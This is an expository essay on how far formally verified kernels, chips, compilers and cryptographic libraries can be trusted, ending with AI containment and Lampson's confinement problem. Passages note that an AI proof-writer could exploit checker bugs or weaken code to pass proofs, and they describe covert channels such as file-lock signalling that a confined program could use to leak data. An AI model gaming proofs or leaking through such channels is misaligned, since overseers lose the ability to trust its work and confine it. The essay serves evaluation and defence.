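The most direct way to look for a trojan is to strip the chip layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout sent to the factory. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). One group made 40 small changes to the layouts of four chips, and the other found 37 of them. All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. The most advanced processors have much smaller features. Changes to the chemical treatment of transistors are harder to see, although researchers later found ways to detect them with an electron microscope.

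Comparing a chip with its original layout to find a trojan requires the layout, which processor manufacturers do not give to customers. It also destroys the chip, so buyers cannot inspect the ones they will use. If a fraction *f* of a large batch contains a trojan, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. With 1 percent of the chips altered, a buyer who inspected 100 without error would still miss the trojan about 37 percent of the time. Sampling is even less useful against an attacker who alters a single chip and makes sure it reaches a particular customer.

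## Checking the proof tools and the edges of the verified code

Proofs about kernels and chips come from software tools. A translator usually turns the source code into logic, a proof assistant or an automatic solver checks the proof, and a compiler turns the same source code into the program that runs. A fault in any of these tools can mean that a theorem looks sound but does not apply to the machine.

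### The core that checks each step

Most of a proof assistant such as Rocq does not have to be trusted. Engineers search for proofs with tactics, which are programs that may be long and full of bugs. A tactic has to produce a complete proof in a simple formal language, and a much smaller program, the core, checks every step against fixed rules. If a tactic produces an invalid proof, the core rejects it. But a bug in the core may let it accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows.

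Lean, another widely used proof assistant, had such a bug until July 2026. For one kind of nested data type, its core dropped parameters that the definition did not use without checking them. An ill-formed argument for one of those parameters could lead to a proof of a contradiction. According to the vulnerability record, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), the false proof contained no axioms and no steps marked as unfinished, so the usual inspection would have missed it. A supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's core. It also passed a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, because that version had an unrelated bug.

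An honest author would be unlikely to trigger the bug, since Lean's normal front end rejects the ill-formed argument. An attacker has to write code that sends the definition straight to the core. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list five soundness faults, two of which also affected users of comparator, the recommended tool for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Adding an external checker would have helped with both, but the Collatz example shows that the checker must be up to date.

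A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis went through a particularly thorough check in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had produced the 17-million-line Lean proof with the company's AI system Claude. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Lean's developers and the community around its mathematical library ran several independent checkers on an exported copy, so that code hidden in the source files could not interfere. They also certified separately that the formal statement correctly expressed the Riemann Hypothesis, which no checker can do. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the exported proof byte for byte.

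### Axioms, gaps and solvers

A sound core establishes only that a theorem follows from its axioms, the statements that its authors told the proof assistant to accept without proof. Authors can also admit a step, which means temporarily accepting it without proof so they can continue with the rest. Rocq and Lean each have a command that lists every axiom and admitted step a theorem depends on. An evaluator should run that command on the final theorem, because a gap in a minor lemma can undermine everything built on it.

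Some axioms are hard to avoid. For example, a proof about code that uses a processor's vector instructions may need axioms stating what those instructions do. An evaluator can compare these axioms with the processor's manual and test them on a real chip.

Automatic solvers are harder to inspect. If a solver finds a counterexample, anyone can check it by substituting the values. If it reports that there is none, the user must trust the solver or ask for a log of its reasoning that can be checked with a small separate program. F*, a language in which researchers have verified several cryptographic libraries, relies on the solver Z3 for many steps. An evaluator can at least identify the steps that depend on a solver and repeat them with a different one.

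The evaluator should also re-run the whole proof from scratch, with every option that skips checks turned off, because an on-screen sign of success is not enough. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a short, meaningless "proof" of that theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text string, not in Lean's core.

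### From the proved source to the shipped program

If the translator mistranslates the source code, the proof is about a different program. The compiler can also mistranslate the code. The binary proof for some configurations of seL4 removes this risk, and the xv6 proof avoids it by starting from the binary. Amazon's proofs about the Nitro Isolation Engine assume that the Rust compiler is correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers have since found a previously undisclosed bug in that compiler. The bug may not affect Nitro, but the assumption clearly carries some risk.

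To confirm that a vendor ships the program it proved, an evaluator can build the proved source with the same tools and settings and compare the result with the vendor's file. This works only if the build always produces the same bytes. On a server with attestation, the evaluator can compare the hash of that build with the hash in the hardware's attestation report.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply. It consists of a paper, a protocol proved secure in Lean, and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not guarantee that the three agree. One of its two verifiers is written in Lean and has a proof that it accepts only what the theorem covers. The program that generates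 the evidence has no formal support, so people have to audit it in the ordinary way.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

A test of C compilers provides the best evidence that proof removes bugs and that the remaining ones cluster at the edges of the verified code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Csmith avoids constructs whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and settings, ran the compiled versions, and compared checksums of the variables' final values. If two checksums differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

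*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. About six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, which has a correctness proof, revealed no errors in its verified optimisation stages. All the other compilers had errors in their optimisation stages.

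The CompCert bugs they did find were outside the proof. Some were in the then-unverified front end, which reads the C code. Another came from the model of the PowerPC processor. Certain instructions have only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the model allowed an offset of any size, so the verified part of the compiler could produce an instruction that does not exist. CompCert's developers responded by extending the proof further into the front end, and by early 2011 Csmith could no longer find mistranslations in the development version. Random testing cannot show that none remain, but it had found mistranslations in every other compiler tested.

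*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by kirancodes, describes a similar case involving a verified Lean implementation of the zlib compression format. Random testing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that a compiled Lean program needs.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols the computers use to reach agreement, which are notoriously hard to get right without proof.

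- Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and other outside services. Chapar's proof, for instance, did not allow for duplicated packets, but its network connection could deliver the same packet twice and so make the data inconsistent.
- Three were in the specifications. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each client's request only once.
- Two were in the verification tools. One tool treated a crash of the prover as a successful proof.

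The faulty assumptions involved only a small part of the TCB, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for that boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An evaluator with limited time should start by checking that boundary.

### The libcrux dispute

A public argument in 2026 concerned how clearly developers tell users which code is verified. The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library in Rust, and verifies parts of it by translating the Rust into F* with a tool called hax. The library includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards for key exchange and digital signatures that are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

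Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, presents thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. He places nine in unverified code and at least four inside the boundary that Cryspen claimed. The main ones fall into these groups:

| Cause | Faults | Claimed status |
|---|---|---|
| Platform-specific code | Wrong byte order on some machines, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal's protocol | Unverified |
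| Missing or wrong checks | A required check on the X25519 key exchange was absent; the ML-DSA signature verifier broke its standard in two ways | Unverified |
| Counter overflow | A message counter returned to zero, so two messages could share a key and counter, as in the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi | Unverified |
| Wrong specification | A rounding constant and a missing step in ML-KEM; a multiplication in ML-DSA, which also made axioms about vector instructions unsound | Verified |
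| False lemma | A statement about unpacking 12-bit numbers in ML-KEM | Verified |

The rounding error is simple enough to check by hand. ML-KEM compresses numbers to *d* bits and later expands them by computing *qy*/2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number, with *q* = 3329. To round a division by *N*, one adds *N*/2 and discards the remainder, so the correct formula is

⌊(*qy* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.

The specification added 1664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329. With *d* = 1 and *y* = 0, the specification wrongly gives 832 instead of 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, a post by Kobeissi's company, states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of *d* that it lists. This exaggerates the error for *d* = 11, where they differ on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

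The code that users run had the correct formula. It also converted a polynomial back from a form used for fast multiplication, a step missing from the specification. Because the code and the specification computed different functions, an attempt to complete the proof should have failed and exposed both mistakes. Nobody noticed them because the build settings accepted the step connecting the code to the specification without proof. Symbolic Software argues instead that a completed proof would have shown the code correct against a wrong definition.

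The false lemma stated that numbers unpacked from 12 bits, which range from 0 to 4095, always fit in one bit. A developer had copied it from the one-bit version without changing the bound. Anyone using the lemma could prove that 5 is less than 2, and from that prove anything. By default, the build accepted slow proofs without checking them, and Symbolic Software found no script or automatic test in the project that changed the default. A status page still listed the file as fully verified, though a comment in the file gave its status as "Lax".

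So the four faults were inside the boundary that Cryspen's documentation claimed, but at least the three in ML-KEM depended on checks that the tools had not carried out. The faults are evidence against the project's account of its proofs, but they don't show that F* accepted a false statement after checking it.

Cryspen replied a week after Kobeissi's first findings, before he published the ones in supposedly verified code. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) acknowledged two bugs in unverified parts of libcrux, one of which he had introduced himself, and wrote that no bugs had so far come to light in the verified code. He added that, besides the proofs, users must trust or test F*, hax, the Rust compiler, system libraries and all the unverified code. As support, he cited nine years of experience with HACL*, an earlier library with 245,000 lines of verified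 F*. Most of the bugs its users found were in hand-written supporting code, and its developers twice found errors in the specifications.

Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides accept that verified libraries have bugs, that many of these are in wrappers and platform-specific code, and that developers must state precisely what they have proved. Bhargavan announced clearer documentation and a clearer policy on security advisories. He later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

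Bhargavan and Symbolic Software differ on whether the proofs ran. Bhargavan wrote that every change to the repository must re-verify all the code before developers accept it, which is hard to reconcile with Symbolic Software's finding that the slow proofs are off by default. An outsider can settle this by turning the slow proofs on and running the build. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports large differences in how the two projects document their scope and run their proofs.

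Kobeissi then examined the translator. In *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), he describes three ways in which the F* version of a program can fail to represent the Rust:

- hax changes the meaning of the code during translation;
- hax represents an operation by an axiom that promises nothing about its result;
- the programmer uses a feature of hax that inserts unproved facts.

He wrote five insecure programs to demonstrate these gaps. All five compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without a warning. An evaluator who doesn't trust the programmer therefore cannot rely on a clean run of hax, and has to compare the Rust with the F* or test the binary separately. Because he made the programs insecure on purpose, they do not show that libcrux contains such flaws.

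### When AI systems write the proofs

AI systems can now write proofs too long for anyone to read. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it does not matter if they produce nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the system has to try again. The hard part is then specifying the right property. He considered it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, which looks too confident after the Lean bugs of the following summer. An AI system that gains by having its proofs accepted has a reason to find such bugs, so up-to-date, independent checkers matter more for its proofs than for those of a human author acting in good faith. Apart from such bugs, Kleppmann is right that the checker rejects invalid steps, and people need to read only the theorem and the model, as with the xv6 proof.

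OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, shows how much a proof's value depends on the statement being proved. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the project takes its specifications from fuzz harnesses, short programs that developers have already written to feed random data into a library. A tool compiles the harness and library into one RISC-V binary, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. The tool then generates the theorem that this binary never crashes, and Claude writes a proof for Rocq to check. The project applied this method to 239 harnesses for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

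A typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but it supports a short claim: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without invalid memory accesses or failed assertions. The claim covers only the calls that the harness makes, in a single-threaded program on a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. People still have to trust the harness, the theorem, the model, Rocq, and the computer Rocq runs on. This is a good standard for stating scope because users can tell whether a particular use of the library is covered.

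When Claude finds a real bug, it changes the library and proves the theorem for the changed version. Claude could cheat by making the program do too little to crash, so the project penalises changes and logs them for audit. An evaluator also has to check that users have the changed version.

Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that passes such a proof and still has a serious bug. Its function for reading a stream of data does this:

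```
if position >= capacity then return 0
if length > capacity then length := capacity
copy length bytes, starting at position
position := position + length
```

The second line should limit the length to `capacity - position`. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, so the position is 0 at the time of the read. The limit is therefore correct, and the theorem holds for every input. But if a program opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice, the second read also passes the check, because 40 is less than 64. The function then copies bytes 40 to 79, the last 16 of which lie beyond the end of the data.

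Lim and colleagues propose replacing such harnesses with ones that turn the input into any sequence of calls the library's rules allow. A proof would then need the invariant that the position never exceeds the capacity, and the second read breaks it. AI agents wrote the new harnesses for 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. On average, the new harnesses include 89.3 percent of each library's functions, compared with 22.1 percent for the old ones. The researchers have not proved the new theorems and offer them as challenges to others.

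Such a proof is supposed to cover every program that uses the library correctly, but even the short example in *Pre-QED* leaves some out. It takes each stream's size from a single byte, so no stream is longer than 255 bytes. It also chooses read lengths from 0 to 63, although the stated rules allow a read that fills the 64-byte buffer. Rocq could accept a correct proof about this harness without exposing either restriction, so someone has to find them by reading the code.

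## Testing the finished machine against its model

Even a proof that passes every check of its tools and axioms is about a model, and only observation can show whether the machine behaves like that model. Testers should check each rule of the model and each assumption of the proof with an experiment that would expose it if it were false. For example, if a proof assumes that no instruction takes more than six cycles, a tester should time every instruction. Feeding the system typical inputs and waiting for a crash is a poor test, because it mostly repeats cases that the theorem already covers.

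That assumption comes from a real proof, and it was false. Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two small processors with their security proofs and broke proven properties of both. The processors are called Sancus_V and VRASED. Bognar and colleagues ran their attacks on cycle-accurate simulations of the published circuits, so faults in manufacture played no part. They traced the failures to three causes:

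- the implementation differs from the model;
- the attacker can do something that the model leaves out;
- the reasoning in the proof is wrong.

In the slides *Beyond the Surface*, Van Bulck (2024) reported more than 16 mismatches and omissions. That total also draws on a second study, from 2024.

### What the two proofs claimed

Both systems extend openMSP430, an open-source version of a 16-bit Texas Instruments microcontroller. It has no caches, branch predictor or virtual memory, so it should be among the easiest processors to model accurately.

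Sancus adds enclaves, regions of memory that only the enclave's own code can reach. Interrupts make them harder to protect. The processor finishes its current instruction before it responds to an interrupt, so an attacker who sets a timer and measures the delay learns how long that instruction took. If two branches of the enclave's program contain different instructions, the delay can reveal which branch ran. Sancus_V, a version from 2020, adds waiting time before the attacker's interrupt handler starts, so that the delay is always the same, and again when the enclave resumes.

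Its designers proved on paper that interrupts give an attacker no extra power. For any two enclaves *M* and *M*′,

if no attacker without interrupts can tell *M* from *M*′, then no attacker with interrupts can.

Noninterference would be a stronger guarantee than this theorem, which still holds if an enclave leaks its secret without any interrupt. The enclave's programmer has to prevent such leaks.

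VRASED provides attestation for devices too small for an ordinary TEE. A remote verifier sends a challenge, and code in the device's read-only memory answers with a keyed hash of the device's memory. According to *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019), the proof guarantees that the hash covers exactly the memory being attested and that this memory does not change once the calculation has started, so malware cannot relocate partway through to avoid being hashed. The developers verified the hardware modules with a model checker and took the hash function from the verified library HACL\*. They then used a theorem prover to show that the properties of the parts imply the security of the whole. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) compares VRASED with the original Sancus and another design, and describes it as the only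 one of the three with a formal proof and the only one secure in the presence of DMA.

### Where the circuit differed from the model

Sancus_V had seven mismatches between circuit and model. The simplest concerned the six-cycle limit. When an interrupt arrives just as an instruction starts, the handler is meant to start six cycles later, however long the instruction takes. If the instruction takes one cycle, for example, the processor waits five more. But one instruction, which copies data between two places in code memory, takes seven cycles, so the handler starts a cycle late and the attacker can tell which instruction ran.

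Another mismatch involved access to memory. The model forbids an enclave to touch unprotected memory while it runs, but the circuit allowed it. Consider an enclave that does this:

```
if secret = 0 then
    write 42 to public memory
    wait one cycle
else
    wait one cycle
    write 42 to public memory
```

Padding makes both branches take the same time, and both leave the same value in public memory, so an attacker who has to wait until the end learns nothing. An attacker who interrupts during the first instruction can check whether 42 is in public memory yet, and so tell which branch is running.

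Bognar and colleagues published patches for the mismatches, but described them as ad hoc and warned that they could not guarantee the absence of further flaws. Two years later, Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, automated the search with a tool called ALVIE. It learns a model from the running system, without looking at the design:

1. The user describes what the attacker may do and what the enclave may contain, as patterns that generate many possible programs.
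2. ALVIE builds programs from these patterns, runs them on a simulator generated from the Sancus source code, and records what an attacker would see.
3. From the records it constructs a finite-state machine that predicts the observations for every permitted sequence of actions. It tests the predictions on random sequences and corrects the machine when one is wrong.
4. It repeats this for each value of the secret, with and without interrupts, and compares the results. A difference that appears only with interrupts contradicts the Sancus_V theorem.

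ALVIE rediscovered six of the seven mismatches. It missed the seventh because that one requires several enclaves, which the tool could not yet create. Busi and colleagues also ran it on successive versions of the source code. Each attack stopped working in the version that patched it and failed in every later version, so none of the patches had been undone.

But the fully patched version still leaked. When an enclave accessed forbidden memory, the processor reset, whereas in the model it raises an exception that software can handle. An enclave could also reset the processor on purpose, which is impossible in the model. With "reset" in place of "write 42" in the example above, the attacker can again tell the branches apart. If the interrupt arrives during the first instruction, the handler runs before the reset in only one of the branches.

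When ALVIE finds a leak, it produces a program that demonstrates the leak, and developers can keep that program as a test for future versions. When it finds none, it gives a statistical guarantee. With the settings Busi and colleagues chose, it tests its first candidate model on 530 random sequences and each later candidate on about 69 more than the previous one. Their theorem gives about 96 percent confidence that the verdict is correct with a probability of at least 96 percent.

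Those percentages apply to sequences that the tool picks at random, while an attacker looks for the rare ones. Random tests would almost certainly miss the lock that opens after four billion cycles. The guarantee also covers only the attackers and enclaves that the user described. This is good evidence that a patch works, but a much weaker replacement for the broken proof, because the original theorem was supposed to cover every enclave.

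A narrower assumption can sometimes be tested completely. Van Bulck describes MicroProfiler, a 2023 project that generates every instruction of the processor, measures what each one leaks, and passes the results to a compiler that balances the branches. Such a test would have caught the seven-cycle instruction.

### What the model left out

The DMA attack that Bognar and colleagues discovered works even if the circuit has no mistakes. A device cannot read an enclave's memory directly, but it shares the route to memory with the processor. If both try to use it in the same cycle, the device has to wait. An attacker who controls a device can therefore repeatedly request harmless data and time the replies. A late reply means the enclave was using memory at that moment. Two branches of equal length can still use memory in different cycles, and the pattern of delays then shows which one ran.

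A theorem about an attacker without a DMA device remains true, much as proofs over the ISA remain true of processors with the Spectre flaw. A tool such as ALVIE will not find a DMA attack unless someone first adds DMA to the attacker's list of actions. An evaluator can draw up that list by going through each component on the chip that shares a resource with the protected code and asking what someone using that component could measure.

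Timing remained a problem even after people knew to look for it. VRASED+, a version of VRASED that also authenticates the verifier's requests, compared the authentication tag on each request with the correct one byte by byte and stopped at the first difference. The comparison took longer the more leading bytes an attacker had guessed correctly. An attacker could therefore work out a 32-byte tag one byte at a time, in at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 attempts in total, instead of searching 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

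The developers replaced the comparison with a function called `secure_memcmp`, which always goes through every byte. Van Dijck, Bognar and Van Bulck (2025), in *Wait a Cycle*, found that it still leaks. It does less work for each byte after the first difference, and it takes a different path depending on which of the two differing bytes is larger. The attacker can therefore use binary search, which needs at most eight attempts per byte, or 256 for the whole tag, making the attack faster than it was before the repair. Three later designs with security proofs, RATA, ACFA and TRAIN, use the same function.

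Van Dijck and colleagues found similar leaks in other layers. Some compilers split the comparison of two 64-bit numbers into 16-bit pieces and stop at the first mismatch, although the source code contains a single equality test. A current version of GCC does this for the MSP430, while the old compiler supplied with Sancus does not. The cryptographic circuit in Sancus also compares tags 16 bits at a time and stops at the first mismatch, which the researchers exploited to inject forged messages into a running application. Reading the source code cannot rule out such leaks, so testers have to measure the finished program on the processor that will run it.

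### A theorem that was false of its own model

Until 2024, people had found mistakes in Sancus_V's circuit but not in the reasoning behind it. After ALVIE exposed the resets, its developers recommended changing the circuit to raise exceptions, as the model does. Busi, Degano and colleagues then showed in *Exceptions Prove the Rule* that a circuit that follows the model would also leak. Several of Sancus_V's designers took part in this work.

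Their counterexample is an enclave in which both branches end with a forbidden write to public memory:

```
if secret = 0 then
    forbidden write (6 cycles)
else
    wait 1 cycle
    wait 1 cycle
    forbidden write (4 cycles)
```

In the model, the processor raises the exception when the write ends, six cycles after the branch in both cases, so an attacker without interrupts cannot tell them apart. An attacker who schedules an interrupt immediately after the branch can, by observing which handler starts. If the secret is not zero, the interrupt arrives during a one-cycle wait and the interrupt handler runs. If the secret is zero, the interrupt arrives during the six-cycle write. When the write ends, the exception takes priority and the exception handler runs instead.

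The two enclaves satisfy the theorem's condition but violate its conclusion, so the theorem is false for the model it describes. Busi and colleagues confirmed the leak on the published circuit when it was configured to raise exceptions.

The repair starts the exception handler a fixed six cycles after the forbidden write begins, so the handler runs after six cycles in one branch and eight in the other. An attacker without interrupts can now tell the enclaves apart too, so interrupts no longer add anything and the theorem is true again. Restoring the theorem does not close the leak, but the programmer can now see it by reasoning about an attacker without interrupts, and knows to avoid such code.

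The definitions of the Sancus_V model fill about 35 pages, and the proof was on paper. Busi and colleagues conclude that such proofs need a proof assistant. A proof assistant with a sound core would have rejected the false step, so that step is the easiest of the three causes to eliminate. It would not have caught the problems with the seven-cycle instruction or the DMA device.

### A red team inside a helicopter

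Some verified systems have also withstood attacks in testing. The US defence research agency DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter's mission computer ran seL4, which isolated the critical software from less trustworthy parts, such as the Linux system that handled the camera.

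Before the rebuild, a red team hired to attack the system could easily take control. Afterwards, the team had six weeks and far more access than a real attacker could expect, including the quadcopter's source code. On the helicopter, the testers started with control of the camera's Linux system but could not break out of it or disrupt the flight. During a test flight in February 2017, rogue camera software and an infected maintenance device attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely.

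Giving the red team access to the camera system was a sensible use of its time. People keep finding flaws in Linux, so a careful designer assumes that an attacker will get in. According to the seL4 theorem, that attacker cannot go further, and the testers could check this on the real machine from the first day. Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme at DARPA, remarked that the outcome agreed with the theorem but was worth checking.

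The attackers' later failure is more informative because their earlier success showed that they could find serious weaknesses in this kind of system. But six weeks without a break-in is limited evidence. Sancus_V had been public for about two years before anyone reported that one of its instructions took a cycle too long, and the people who found this were comparing the model's rules with the circuit one at a time. A red team trying to crash a helicopter may never make that comparison. The two methods catch different faults, and a system important enough to verify probably warrants both. HACMS also proved much less about the rest of the vehicles' software than about the kernel, so its results support the overall design, which separates critical from uncritical parts, more than they support any one theorem.

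### What a certificate covers

Most buyers can't hire a red team, so they rely on certificates. The main international scheme for security products is the Common Criteria, which succeeded the Orange Book and its European counterparts. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, which describes the product, the threats it resists and the assumptions made about its surroundings. An approved laboratory checks the evidence and tests the product, and a government body issues the certificate.

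The scheme has seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). At a higher level, the laboratory examines more evidence and simulates a more capable attacker, but the product does not necessarily have more security functions.

| Level | Main evidence about the design | Attacker that the testers simulate |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 to EAL3 | Descriptions of the interfaces, and from EAL2 of the design | Basic |
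| EAL4 | A more detailed design, and access to the source code | Somewhat above basic |
| EAL5 | Descriptions in a structured, semi-formal notation | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy | High |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and formal high-level design, with a proof that they correspond | High |

The plus sign in "EAL5+" means that the product also met some requirement beyond its level. Chips for bank cards and passports are usually certified at EAL5+ or EAL6+ and tested against the most capable class of attacker. Even EAL7 does not require a proof about the source code, so the verification boundary can lie above the code, as it could for an A1 system.

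An evaluation assurance level (EAL) means little without the security target. Microsoft obtained an EAL4+ certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, under a profile written for well-managed sites whose users are not hostile and make at most casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it did not cover computers facing determined attackers on the internet.

A certificate also applies only to the version that the laboratory examined, set up according to the evaluated instructions. A new chip revision, a software patch or a different setting can introduce a flaw that nobody has looked for. Manufacturers can extend a certificate to minor changes after a short review, but larger changes need a new evaluation. Owners may therefore have to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest security fixes, which is usually safer.

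### Weak keys from certified chips

Infineon, a German manufacturer, sold certified security chips for identity cards, laptops and login tokens. In October 2017, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed that the chips' software library generated weak RSA keys. The flaw, known as ROCA, had been in certified products since at least 2012.

A safe way to choose the secret primes *p* and *q* of an RSA key is to pick large numbers at random until two of them are prime. To save time, Infineon's library only considered numbers of the form

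*p* = *kM* + (65537ᵃ mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of the first 126 primes for a 2,048-bit key, and the library chose *k* and *a* at random. No such number is divisible by a small prime, which speeds up the search. But *M* has about 971 bits and *p* has 1,024, which leaves only about 53 bits for *k*. This structure let the researchers adapt a known factoring method. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 processor-years, which an attacker could spread over many rented machines for around $40,000.

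An outsider could have detected the problem from public keys alone. Because 11 divides *M*, *p* leaves the same remainder as 65537ᵃ when divided by 11. That remainder is always 1 or 10, since 65537 leaves 10 and 10² = 100 leaves 1. The same is true of *q*, and therefore of the public number *N* = *pq*, whereas a properly generated *N* can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. When divided by 37, a faulty *N* leaves only 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possible remainders. A properly generated key fits both patterns by chance about once in 60 times, so if a few dozen keys from one type of chip all fit, there is no doubt that the keys are faulty.

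The researchers found the flaw after collecting millions of keys from many libraries and smart cards and comparing their statistics. Tests of the chip's random number generator would not have revealed it, because the fault lay in how the library turned random bits into primes. Users relied on the keys being unpredictable, so a test has to examine the keys themselves. Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with affected chips, and in November 2017 it suspended their certificates until the owners had updated them.

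### Fourteen years of leaking signatures

Infineon's library had another flaw, which lasted much longer. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on the way it produced signatures with ECDSA, a widely used standard. For each signature, the chip picks a secret number *k* that it must never reuse or reveal. From *k* it derives a public value *r*, and then it calculates

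*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*,

where *h* is a hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. The pair (*r*, *s*) is the signature. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to obtain the key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*.

The library computed *k*⁻¹ with a version of Euclid's algorithm in which the number and length of the steps depend on the input. Roche held a probe close to the chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions and worked out the timing of the steps from them. An attacker must have the device for a few minutes, open it and use equipment worth about €10,000. This makes the attack impractical against most people, but these chips are supposed to withstand attackers with this kind of access and equipment.

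According to Roche, the flaw had survived for 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels of testing. Fewer of those evaluations involved a fresh examination than the number suggests, because the products shared one library and the scheme lets a later evaluation reuse earlier results. But cryptographers had known for decades that the timing of this algorithm can reveal its input. A rule requiring every operation on *k* to run in constant time would have prevented the flaw, and a laboratory with access to the source code could have checked compliance by reading one function.

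The best-known affected product was the YubiKey 5, a login token. Its maker, Yubico, had already replaced Infineon's library with its own in firmware version 5.7, released in May 2024. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so every token sold with an earlier version still has the flaw.

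## Judging a claim that an AI system is provably contained

A claim that an AI system cannot escape the computer it runs on depends on the same processors, firmware and kernels as any other claim of verified security, so the same checks apply. It also raises the question of whether what the system is allowed to send out is safe, which proofs about kernels and chips do not address.

### The confinement problem

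Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. He assumed that ordinary access control already worked and listed the remaining ways the data could leak. The program could keep the data in its own memory until the owner next used it, or write the data to one of the owner's files. It could encode a few bits in the customer's bill, since the owner gets a copy. It could also vary its disk use while another program measured the resulting slowdown.

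A confined program can leak data using only file locks. Suppose the system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it. To send a 1, the confined program opens a file for reading, and to send a 0 it leaves the file closed. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files work the same way to signal "bit ready" and "bit received", so the two programs can exchange a message of any length without writing anything to a file.

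Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. He considered this impractical, because even reading a disk involves the operating system. A milder rule lets the program call others that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system then has to be trusted, and it must block every channel. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. The developers of seL4 still face this difficulty, because their confidentiality theorem assumes a complete list of channels and they know that their list is incomplete.

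For channels that cannot be closed, Lampson proposed that the customer determine everything the program sends through them. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system can add dummy disk reads so the load follows a pattern set in advance. This cannot work for an AI system's answers, because a customer who could determine the answers would not need the system.

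The customer can still accept some leakage and limit its rate, which Lampson offered as the less demanding alternative. If an AI system can only choose from 16 fixed replies, each reply carries at most 4 bits. A free reply of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry about 6,600 bits, which is enough for a short malicious program.

### Channels and content

"Provably contained" can refer to either of two claims:

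- **Channels:** the AI system can affect the rest of the world only through the channels on a list.
- **Content:** whatever it sends through those channels is harmless.

Lampson dealt only with channels. He recognised that a program might also fail to do what its owner advertised, but he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. He was less concerned about this because wrong answers at least leave the customer with evidence for a claim against the owner. This helps little if the answer is software with a hidden flaw, because the customer may not notice the flaw until someone exploits it.

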